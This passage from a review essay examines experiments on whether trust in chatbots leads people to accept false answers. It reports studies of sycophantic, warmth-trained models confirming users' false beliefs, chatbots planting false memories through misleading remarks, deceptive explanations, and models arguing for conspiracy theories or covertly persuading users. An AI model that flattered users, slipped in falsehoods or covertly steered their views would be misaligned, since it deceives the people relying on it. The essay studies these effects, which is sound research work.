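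Shaw and Nave also measured trust after the task, so their results have the same timing problem. However, they weaken the alternative explanation that people who reason well both distrust AI and notice its errors. Participants took a short intelligence test and rated how much they enjoy thinking hard, and both measures correlated at most weakly with trust (all correlations were between -.19 and .19). Differences in reasoning ability are therefore unlikely to explain most of the link between trust and following wrong answers.

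Experiments that change what people know about a source give better evidence on causation. *Source Credibility and Chatbots* (Schmidt, 2026), a University of Central Florida dissertation, describes three experiments in which a chatbot gave participants a mix of true and false statements and they judged whether each was true. In the first, Schmidt told participants how accurate the chatbot was and what kind of training it had, and both affected how often they believed the false statements. In the third, a history of errors also affected belief. The second varied whether the chatbot used voice or text and whether it seemed male, female or neither, and found only trends.

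This supports the claim that trust changes belief in falsehoods, but it does not show that the participants were gullible. Someone who hears that a chatbot is highly accurate has good reason to believe more of what it says, and will also believe more of its errors.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* reports a 2024 experiment in which participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell which speakers were lying, with advice from an AI. When the AI was poor and nobody told them so, they did worse than they would have done alone. When the researchers disclosed its true quality, their performance recovered. A good AI improved their performance with or without disclosure. Participants had apparently assumed that an AI they knew nothing about would be good at the task.

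A familiar name can have a similar effect outside chatbots. Vaccari et al. (2025), in *Credibility as a double edged sword*, showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users true or false news messages, either attributed to BBC News or with no source. The BBC's name made messages seem more credible, and people responded to false messages with the BBC's name much as they did to true ones.

Not every cue of authority makes people accept more false answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) studied community health workers using a chatbot with different social framings. Overall, they followed 84.7% of its correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. When the chatbot was framed as a friend, they followed 90% of the incorrect answers. When it was framed as the health department, they followed only 9.1% of the incorrect answers but 90.5% of the correct ones. Perhaps the official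 framing led workers to compare the advice with what they had learned in training. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of the health department framing could be anything from slight to very large.

Experiments that change only the source of the advice have produced conflicting results. An influential early one is by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*. Their outline, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023), describes the game. One player decides whether to keep a sum of money or send it to a partner. If sent, the sum triples, and the partner either returns half or keeps everything. In one round, the player gets advice based on the partner's past decisions, supposedly from an expert or an AI, without having seen how good the advice is. Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing the advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much. They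 followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, which often harmed their own results and sometimes harmed others.

*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a thesis that used a simplified version of the game, did not find this. Participants took advice from ChatGPT about as often as from another participant, whether or not they were short of time. This non-significant result does not prove that the source makes no difference, and the thesis compared ChatGPT with another participant, not an expert. But Landrum and colleagues also found that people were almost as willing to recommend following medical advice from an AI as from a nurse. Being told only that advice comes from an AI probably influences people less than being told how accurate that AI is.

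### Following advice without trusting it

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people may rely on an AI system to save time. A small experiment gives some idea of how often people act on bad advice they doubt.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help. None were cybersecurity professionals, and all believed they were testing how useful the chatbot was. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version that gave bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters, running several antivirus programs at once, or turning off the automatic screen lock.

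Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. They completed 16 of 30 tasks using it. But Lit and colleagues classed participants as trusting the bad chatbot on only 11 tasks and distrusting it on 17, and left two unclassified. Even if participants followed the advice on all 11 tasks where they trusted the chatbot and on both unclassified tasks, they must have followed advice they distrusted on at least three. One participant had "little confidence" in the chatbot's instructions for setting up a firewall but followed them, explaining that they had no experience of configuring one. Another doubted the password advice and got no convincing reasons for it when they asked, but still made a password from a person's name and a pet's name.

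The set-up encouraged this. Participants could not look anything up online, and the written instructions told them to complete each task based on the chatbot's advice. They also knew that researchers were watching. At home, the participant with the firewall might have searched for a guide or left the settings alone. An employee with a deadline and only the company chatbot to ask would be in a situation more like that of the participants.

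Participants' prior knowledge made a large difference. Five of the six people who got bad advice about the screen lock distrusted it, since anyone can see the risk of leaving a laptop open. Four of the six who got bad advice about antivirus software trusted it. A second antivirus program sounds like a sensible backup, and seeing the problem takes some technical knowledge. The groups were tiny, but these results fit the idea of epistemic vigilance better than Yazan and colleagues' result on familiarity does. The laptop tasks drew on practical knowledge that some participants had, whereas hardly anyone in the quiz knew the answers.

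Participants also judged the chatbot by its directions for finding settings, which they could check immediately. Their trust often rose when the directions worked and fell when they didn't, regardless of the quality of the security advice. On the screen lock task, one man's trust rating rose from two to three after the chatbot correctly told him where to find the setting, even though he thought its advice to disable the lock was wrong.

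## Which features of a chatbot raise trust without making it more accurate?

Designers can make a chatbot chattier, friendlier or wordier without changing how often it is right. These changes might lead people to rate it as more trustworthy or to believe more of its false answers, and one effect can occur without the other. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, people agreed with more false answers from a warm chatbot but did not report more trust in chatbots.

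### Conversation and static text

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave people the same information in one of three formats: a page that looked like Wikipedia, a recording of ChatGPT typing it out, or a video of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, speaking it. Across two experiments, 1,222 people rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each text was. Half of the texts contained errors, some of which a reader could catch without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises when you meet a wolf so that it won't notice you.

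In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate texts from flawed ones when they heard them from Alexa than when they read them on a static page. The difference between ChatGPT and the static page was not significant in the first experiment (*p* = .212) but was in the second (*p* = .029), so the evidence that typed chat makes people less discerning is weaker than the evidence for voice. Brand names made no difference to this pattern in the second experiment, where half of the participants saw or heard unbranded versions.

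Participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants, yet they were better at spotting errors in the encyclopedia. Their trust ratings were therefore a poor guide to which source was most likely to mislead them.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) found a clearer effect of typed chat when they tested health claims. They showed 405 people, mostly young women in Poland, screenshots of an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a discussion forum. Everyone read two true claims (a warm foot bath can help bring down a fever, and vitamin C does not prevent infections) and two false ones (urine therapy works, and 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication), and rated each from 1 ("definitely not credible") to 5 ("definitely credible").

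| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The chat format made false claims seem more credible but barely changed how credible true ones seemed, so readers' discernment between the two fell by nearly half. The average rating for false claims was still below the midpoint of 3, so the typical chat reader doubted them, though less firmly.

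The researchers had also predicted that people would find the chatbot's texts more credible overall than the article, but the difference was not statistically significant (0.15 points, *p* = .199). People who used chatbots often were no more or less inclined to believe the chatbot's texts (*r* = .01).

The forum did worse than the chatbot, which is hard to explain with the machine heuristic, since people write forum posts. Something about conversation in general may be responsible. Anderl and colleagues point to the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a conversation expect each other to try to tell the truth. Their participants felt more as though they were dealing with an intelligent being when they watched ChatGPT than when they read the encyclopedia (3.72 against 2.49 out of 7 in the first experiment), and those who felt this more strongly found the information more credible.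 But this is only a correlation, and controlling for the feeling did not shrink the effect of format much.

Details of the experiment's design could also explain the difference. In Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's screenshots, the forum username suggested health expertise, and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons that the chat lacked. The experiment used only four claims, so one unusual claim could have had a large influence. The researchers suggest that chatbots' fluent wording makes people less vigilant, but they kept the texts closely matched across formats, so wording can't explain much of the difference they found.

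Some results go against the idea that conversation makes people less careful. Anderl and colleagues cite a study that found no difference in credibility between Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text when ChatGPT's conversational side was less obvious. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* reports an experiment in which people rated how likely they were to eat at a restaurant, sometimes without being told its grade. They reacted more negatively to the missing grade in a conversation than in a Yelp-style listing. They were also more likely to mention it when explaining their decision, especially if the conversation included a pause. These findings are compatible with the others because a fluent false answer doesn't leave the noticeable gap in a conversation that an evasive reply does.

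Participants in the two credibility studies could not talk to the chatbot themselves, and real conversation may have a larger effect, at least on trust. Researchers told Penn State that people in their study liked having a human conversation with ChatGPT and trusted it more as a result. *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that people's trust in health information from a language model depended on how usable they found the interface. Neither result is about whether people believe false information.

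### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people believe an answer more when it comes with a longer explanation. For this test, 179 people read responses to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. The shortest responses, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Others added a brief explanation (a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words).

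People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. Hedged wording lowered their confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used a measure called AUC to test whether the extra text helped people judge the answers. AUC is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The average was 0.57 for answers with no explanation and 0.54 for those with a long one. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on how well people told right answers from wrong ones as if it had an effect.

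Longer explanations increased people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Most participants knew too little to judge the content, so they had little to go on except how thorough the answer looked. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

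The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people did when reading the models' ordinary explanations. The AUC was about 0.75 to 0.78 for the probabilities and about 0.59 to 0.60 for the people. The explanations did not convey the models' useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models answered only 50 to 63% correctly. A current chatbot would deserve more confidence on the same questions, but readers would still be swayed by the length of its answers.

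Length often goes with fluency, or how easily a person can take in a text. Anderl and colleagues found that people who considered the information easier to process also found it more credible. But people found Alexa harder to follow than either kind of text and still rated its information as more credible than the encyclopedia's. Fluency therefore can't explain the effect of format. It may still make a message more believable, but testing that would require an experiment that varies only how easy the text is to read.

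### Friendly and scientific personas

A persona is a character that designers give a chatbot through its style of writing. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) compared a friendly persona, which used emojis, jokes and informal language, with a scientific one, which quoted statistics and cited experts. The 57 participants each clicked through a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health with one persona, assigned at random. Both personas gave the same facts over three replies, one of which contained an error. Each reply linked to two pages with accurate information. Afterwards, participants answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

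Degachi and colleagues expected the scientific persona to seem more competent and to lead people to check less and accept more errors. They found no significant difference between the scientific and friendly personas in trust, agreement with the chatbot or accuracy. Participants opened the source pages more often with the friendly persona, although the number of different links they clicked did not depend on persona alone. People with low health literacy (difficulty finding, understanding and using health information) instead checked more with the scientific persona. Perhaps they found its answers harder to understand and looked for a clearer explanation.

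This result about checking is fragile because a few unusual participants could have produced both the overall difference and the reversal. Two-thirds of the participants clicked no links, and four people who each opened source pages more than 20 times accounted for at least 40% of all visits. The statistical model also had 18 coefficients for 57 people, only 17 of whom had low health literacy.

The lack of an effect on trust is also weak evidence. The small sample may explain it, but people may also see a chatbot as warm and well-meaning even when nobody has designed it to be friendly. On a scale from 3 to 15, where 9 is neutral, participants rated the scientific persona's benevolence at 10.64 and the friendly one's at 10.10. If people already credit a formal chatbot with good intentions, emojis can add less. Several participants also considered the informal style inappropriate for the subject,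 while others found it "nice", so the two reactions may have partly cancelled out.

The source links themselves may have increased trust. One participant was satisfied with the chatbot partly because it "pasted source links", but admitted not checking them. Degachi and colleagues gave every participant links, so they could not measure how much the links affected trust.

### Human-likeness and an outgoing manner

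Making a chatbot seem more human seems to affect people's view of its character more than their beliefs. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a chatbot's response. The researchers varied how human the chatbot seemed and, separately, whether it sided with the user. Human-likeness raised moral trust in the chatbot by 0.39 points. The changes in trust in its performance (0.15) and in people's belief that they were in the right (0.17) were too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment tested beliefs about a personal dispute, so it doesn't show whether a human-like chatbot would be more convincing about a fact such as a drug dose.

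An outgoing manner might matter more when people are choosing an adviser. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 31 people interested in investing try two chatbot advisers built on the same small language model, one with an outgoing persona and the other with a conscientious one. Participants played an investor with particular needs, discussed four stocks with each adviser and ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in them. The researchers measured how closely these rankings matched a financial expert's, using a correlation that runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

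| Measure | Conscientious | Outgoing | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to use the adviser (1–7) | 4.89 | 5.46 | .005 |
| Content to rely on the adviser (1–7) | 5.04 | 5.15 | .600 |
| Adviser has good knowledge (1–7) | 5.96 | 6.08 | .538 |
| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.26 | 0.12 | not reported |

People were more willing to use the outgoing adviser, though their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to it. The figures only partly support Takayanagi and colleagues' conclusion that people trusted the worse adviser more. Willingness to use an adviser is a trust intention, and the ratings closest to trusting belief hardly differed. "Emotional trust", the second row of the table, was significantly higher for the outgoing adviser only among people for whom both advisers had picked up at least half of the investor's preferences (5.24 against 4.71, *p* = .034). With seven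 ratings tested in two groups, one such result could easily be due to chance.

The difference in rankings may also be due to chance. With only four stocks, swapping two adjacent stocks in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.2, so an average difference of 0.14 is small.

The outgoing persona also changed the information the adviser gave. It used more positive words and fewer that expressed uncertainty, and it tended to emphasize a stock's attractions and skip serious drawbacks. If people did make worse choices with this persona, the reason may have been worse information rather than its charm.

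### When warmth changes the answers

A chatbot's warmth can make people less guarded, so that they accept more of the same false answers, as seems to have happened in Yazan and colleagues' quiz. It can also make the answers themselves worse.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether training a chatbot to sound warmer makes it less accurate. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and factual accuracy the same. They then trained five language models on the rewritten responses and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

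The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. Warmth training raised them by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increases were largest on medicine (8.6 points) and common misconceptions (8.4), and smaller on conspiracy theories (5.4) and trivia (4.9). The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract are well above the average for ordinary questions.

What the user added to the question also mattered:

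| What the user's message included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's false beliefs, for example when a user asks for the capital of France and adds that they think it is London. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), summarizing the research, gives a medical example in which most models will confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one may treat the idea as a fascinating possibility. Frightened people who already half believe the hoax most need to hear that it is false.

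Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether further training of any kind, rather than warmth, had caused the warm models' extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which got worse at general knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem. Warm responses were shorter on average, but allowing for length only reduced the increase in errors to 6.99 points.

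Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. In experiments on people, a researcher who uses instructions to make a chatbot friendly may therefore change its accuracy as well as its manner. Both Yazan and colleagues and Degachi and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling which facts each version gave, but Takayanagi and colleagues did not.

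Training for warmth leads to errors for two likely reasons. The first is that people often soften or avoid hard truths to be kind, so a model that learns a warm style from human writing may also learn to avoid contradiction. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* notes that a model can seem more helpful by assuming the user is right, and cites an experiment in which models did much worse at simple arithmetic after a user stated that 1 + 1 = 956446. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that the same kind of training encourages long, overly convincing explanations, because people prefer them.

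*Nature* published these results in April 2026, but the models date from 2024. A company with a more elaborate training process may be able to make a chatbot both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that messages combining a factual question, a strong emotion and a false belief may be rare in practice. They measured the models' errors but did not test whether users believed them.

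*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports an experiment about personal conflicts. People who read a response that sided with them were much more convinced that they were right (by 2.08 points) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 1.34). They also trusted the chatbot's performance more (by 0.46), placed more moral trust in it (by 0.59) and were more likely to say they would use it again (by 0.82). Unlike most features in this section, agreement clearly raised both trust and belief. Companies have a commercial reason not to reduce it, since people say they are more likely to return to a chatbot that agrees with them.

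When a chatbot makes more errors and users also accept more of its false answers, the two effects multiply. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 12% of questions and users accept 35% of its false answers, roughly the rate for a typical user of the neutral chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' quiz. Users would then accept a false answer on 4.2% of all questions. Raising the error rate by 7.43 points would increase this to 6.8%, and raising acceptance to 53%, as the warm chatbot did in the quiz, would increase it to 6.4%. Both changes together would increase it to 10.3%, about two and a half times the original figure. The calculation combines results from different models and questions, so it is only an illustration and doesn't estimate the rate for any real chatbot.

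### Which features change belief?

The evidence of an effect on belief is strongest for conversational format, long explanations and agreement with the user. Researchers have reliably shown that human-likeness and an outgoing manner affect trust or willingness to use the chatbot, but have not reliably shown that they affect belief.

| Feature | Trust in the chatbot | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational format | Lower than for an encyclopedia (Anderl and colleagues) | Errors harder to spot with voice, less consistently with typed chat; false health claims more credible (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero) |
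| Longer explanation | Not measured separately | More confidence in answers, with no gain in discernment (Steyvers and colleagues) |
| Friendly instead of scientific persona | No significant difference (Degachi and colleagues) | No significant difference |
| Human-likeness | Higher moral trust only | No significant change in belief about a personal conflict |
| Outgoing manner | More willingness to use; little change in other ratings (Takayanagi and colleagues) | Poorer investment rankings, but the gap may be chance |
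| Agreement with the user | Higher | Much stronger belief in being right about a personal conflict |

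## Can people absorb a chatbot's falsehoods without trusting it?

In the laptop experiment by Lit and colleagues, some people acted on a chatbot's advice without believing it. People can also change their beliefs without much trust in the source, because trust is only one reason they accept a claim.

### How a false claim can get past distrust

People judge an argument by its content as well as its source, as Sperber's account of epistemic vigilance holds. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still think its reasons make sense, just as a juror can accept a good point from a lawyer who would have argued the opposite for another client.

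Repetition can also make a claim more believable, because familiar claims feel truer than new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people watched a film of a burglary and then answered questions that contained false details about it. People accepted more of the false details when the questions mentioned them three times instead of once.

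People may remember a detail but forget where it came from. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". A week later, people who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, though the film showed none. Loftus and colleagues call such errors the misinformation effect. One explanation is that people mix up what they saw with what they heard about it afterwards.

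People who distrust chatbots may still absorb a chatbot's falsehood if they forget where it came from. For example, a man might dismiss a chatbot's suggestion to replace table salt with sodium bromide because he distrusts chatbots, but a month later remember only the claim that bromide can replace salt. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) offers some indirect support. Its 184 participants produced ideas and short texts, some with an AI's help, and later misremembered which ones the AI had helped with.

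Misinformation can still affect people after they learn that its source was unreliable, which suggests that it doesn't work only through trust. Loftus and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis of experiments in which researchers warned people about misinformation after they had seen it. On average, the warnings reduced the misinformation effect by nearly half. They eliminated it in some experiments and made no difference in others.

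### False details slipped into a conversation

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested whether a chatbot could add false details to people's memory of an article. First, 180 people each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. They then did a short unrelated task and were randomly divided into five groups of 36. Two groups read a summary of the article by GPT-4o, two discussed the article with GPT-4o, and a control group did neither. One summary group and one discussion group got false points mixed in with true ones. Everyone was then asked whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article. Five of the points were false.

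*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points. They were also the least confident in their memories of all the groups that had used the AI. The misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the control condition, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, a blog post about the experiment, says that the misleading conversation made false memories 2.92 times as likely as reading the article alone. This estimate is rough because each group had only 36 people.

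The same post gives an example of how the chatbot introduced a false point. While discussing shoplifting, it mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for funding surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy. A person can answer that question without deciding whether the rumour is true.

Participants who later said the article had mentioned the rumour were wrong about where it came from. But they may not have believed the rumour, since the researchers asked what was in the article, not what was true. They may also have been trusting the chatbot. Someone who barely remembers an article and assumes the chatbot is describing it accurately could reasonably infer that the article mentioned the rumour. The researchers asked participants how much they distrusted official information, which is different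 from distrusting the chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether people who distrusted the chatbot were less affected.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that such false memories can last. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then had most of them answer questions about it, five of which were misleading. The robbers had come on foot, but when one participant remembered them arriving by car, the chatbot confirmed the memory and explained why the detail mattered.

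Researchers at the MIT Media Lab reported that the chatbot induced more than three times as many false memories as the control, and 1.7 times as many as a written survey with misleading questions. It misled people on 36.4% of their answers, and a week later they had as many false memories as before. People who were less familiar with chatbots were more susceptible, but so were people who were more familiar with AI technology in general. Familiarity is also a poor measure of trust.

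### Explanations for wrong answers

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) did measure trust. The researchers showed 589 Americans 20 true or false news headlines each. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only verdicts, such as "This is false", while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3. Some verdicts were wrong, and the researchers call the reasons given for those verdicts deceptive explanations.

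Wrong verdicts given without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

After the task, participants answered six questions about their trust in the AI, based on Mayer's three dimensions. A wrong verdict raised belief in a false headline by 0.38 points more among participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher. But trust did not predict how much an explanation added to this effect (−0.01, *p* = .59).

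Putting these coefficients together gives a rough idea of what distrust is worth:

| Trust in the AI | Increase in belief from a wrong verdict alone | With a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| One standard deviation above average | 1.09 | 1.40 |

Less trusting people were less affected in both cases, but an explanation moved them nearly as far as a bare verdict moved someone with average trust. This would fit with people accepting a verdict because they trust its source but judging an explanation partly on its content. The experiment may have affected the trust scores, since participants gave them after seeing a series of wrong verdicts.

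Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest this may be because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4.5 can move up only half a point after an honest explanation, but can move down as much as 3.5 points after a deceptive one.

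Participants were less persuaded by explanations that did not logically support the verdict, even if the explanations seemed to support it. But a valid argument can start from a false claim, and people need some knowledge of the subject to notice that. A short test of whether people stop to question their first answer did not predict who resisted the deceptive explanations.

GPT-3 is very old, and the researchers kept only its better explanations. A current chatbot can write more convincing ones and answer objections to them.

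### Arguments for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in real conversations. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false.

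| Chatbot arguing for the conspiracy theory | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, instructed to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. The first version of GPT-4o was about as good at arguing against a conspiracy theory as for one, so arguing for the truth gave it no clear advantage on average.

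Making more false claims did not necessarily make a model more persuasive. Gemini's claims were false 88.6% of the time and Claude's 40.7%, but Claude changed belief more. Even GPT-4o's most accurate conversations arguing for a conspiracy theory increased belief. A chatbot can select suggestive facts and omit the context that would make them seem innocent, so a user who checked every claim might find nothing wrong and still reach a false conclusion.

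Costello and colleagues argue that chatbots persuade people mainly by supplying many apparent facts, which people cannot check during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make them less accurate. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, because a model that makes more factual claims per reply also has more chances to get one wrong. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than static messages it had written, and 36% to 42% of their effect remained a month later.

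Trust in AI was among the best predictors of how far Costello's participants changed their minds. Participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher moved 5.4 points further on average, whichever side the chatbot took. Even if trust one standard deviation below average reduced the first experiment's 13.6-point effect by the full 5.4 points, these participants would still have moved about 8 points towards the conspiracy theory. Costello's participants rated their trust before the conversation, which avoids the timing problem in Danry's experiment and in several of the experiments on trust and false answers.

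People who distrust AI are therefore somewhat harder to mislead, but far from immune. They are also harder to persuade of true things, since less trusting participants changed their beliefs less when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory. *Just the Facts* (2026) still found that these debunking conversations had an effect of 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average in trust.

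*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) gives examples of people resisting a debunking chatbot because they thought it was naive. One person told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," and held on to a conspiracy belief because of that distrust.

Trusting AI was associated with moving more, but frequent users moved 4.2 points less. In KFF's polls, though, people who used AI for health advice trusted it much more than those who did not. Frequent users may have learned from experience where chatbots go wrong, or people who are hard to persuade may use chatbots more. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

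Being persuaded may also increase trust. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy theory and by 0.37 among those whose chatbot argued against it. People rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it. Measuring trust only after the conversation could therefore exaggerate the effect of trust on belief.

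After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them and had a second chatbot correct the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Learning about the deception probably caused some of this fall, but participants still seem to have accepted corrections from one AI just after finding out that another had misled them.

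### Does an "AI-written" label help?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment using messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The sample was over 1,500 Americans, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026). The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labels saying that an AI or a human expert had written them made no significant difference to this, or to how accurate people thought the messages were, even though 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. If people believed messages mainly because they trusted the source, the labels should have changed the messages' effect.

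Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But how persuasive people find an argument may differ from its effect on them. In another experiment in the survey, learning that an AI had written some advice made people rate its source as less competent but did not change their intention to use the advice.

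Knowing that they are talking to an AI can make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' views on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought its position was fixed and saw little point in arguing. That reason has little to do with believing that the AI is competent or honest. People might argue harder about something more important than when to exercise.

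An AI label also gives people no new information if they already know they are talking to a chatbot. In the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no label knew that they had talked to one. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, however, made it less persuasive. They also exchanged more messages with it, perhaps because they were arguing back. In Mayer's terms, people learn little about a source's integrity from an AI label, but a disclosure of the source's aims gives them a specific reason to question its claims.

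All of these experiments used opinions or advice, so they are only indirect evidence about false claims. A label might matter more when someone has to take a fact on trust, with no argument to assess.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic of conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead had people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

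Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point when people had to choose a side. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the political danger, because chatbots cannot force people into such conversations. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion in experiments has not translated into persuasion in the real world.

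This seems to conflict with the experiment on false memories, in which a few covert remarks were enough to create false memories. But participants in that experiment discussed one article with the chatbot and answered questions about it immediately afterwards, whereas someone using a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely bring up economic policy in eight weeks. An opinion on a policy may also be harder to change than a memory of a detail in an article. And the chatbot in the eight-week study argued for a position, which it could do without saying anything false.

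The field experiment is good evidence that occasional covert arguments do little to change political opinions. It is less reassuring about false answers to people's questions, because someone who asks a chatbot what to use instead of salt has already raised the subject and wants an answer.

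## Do people recognise and follow wrong medical advice from a chatbot?

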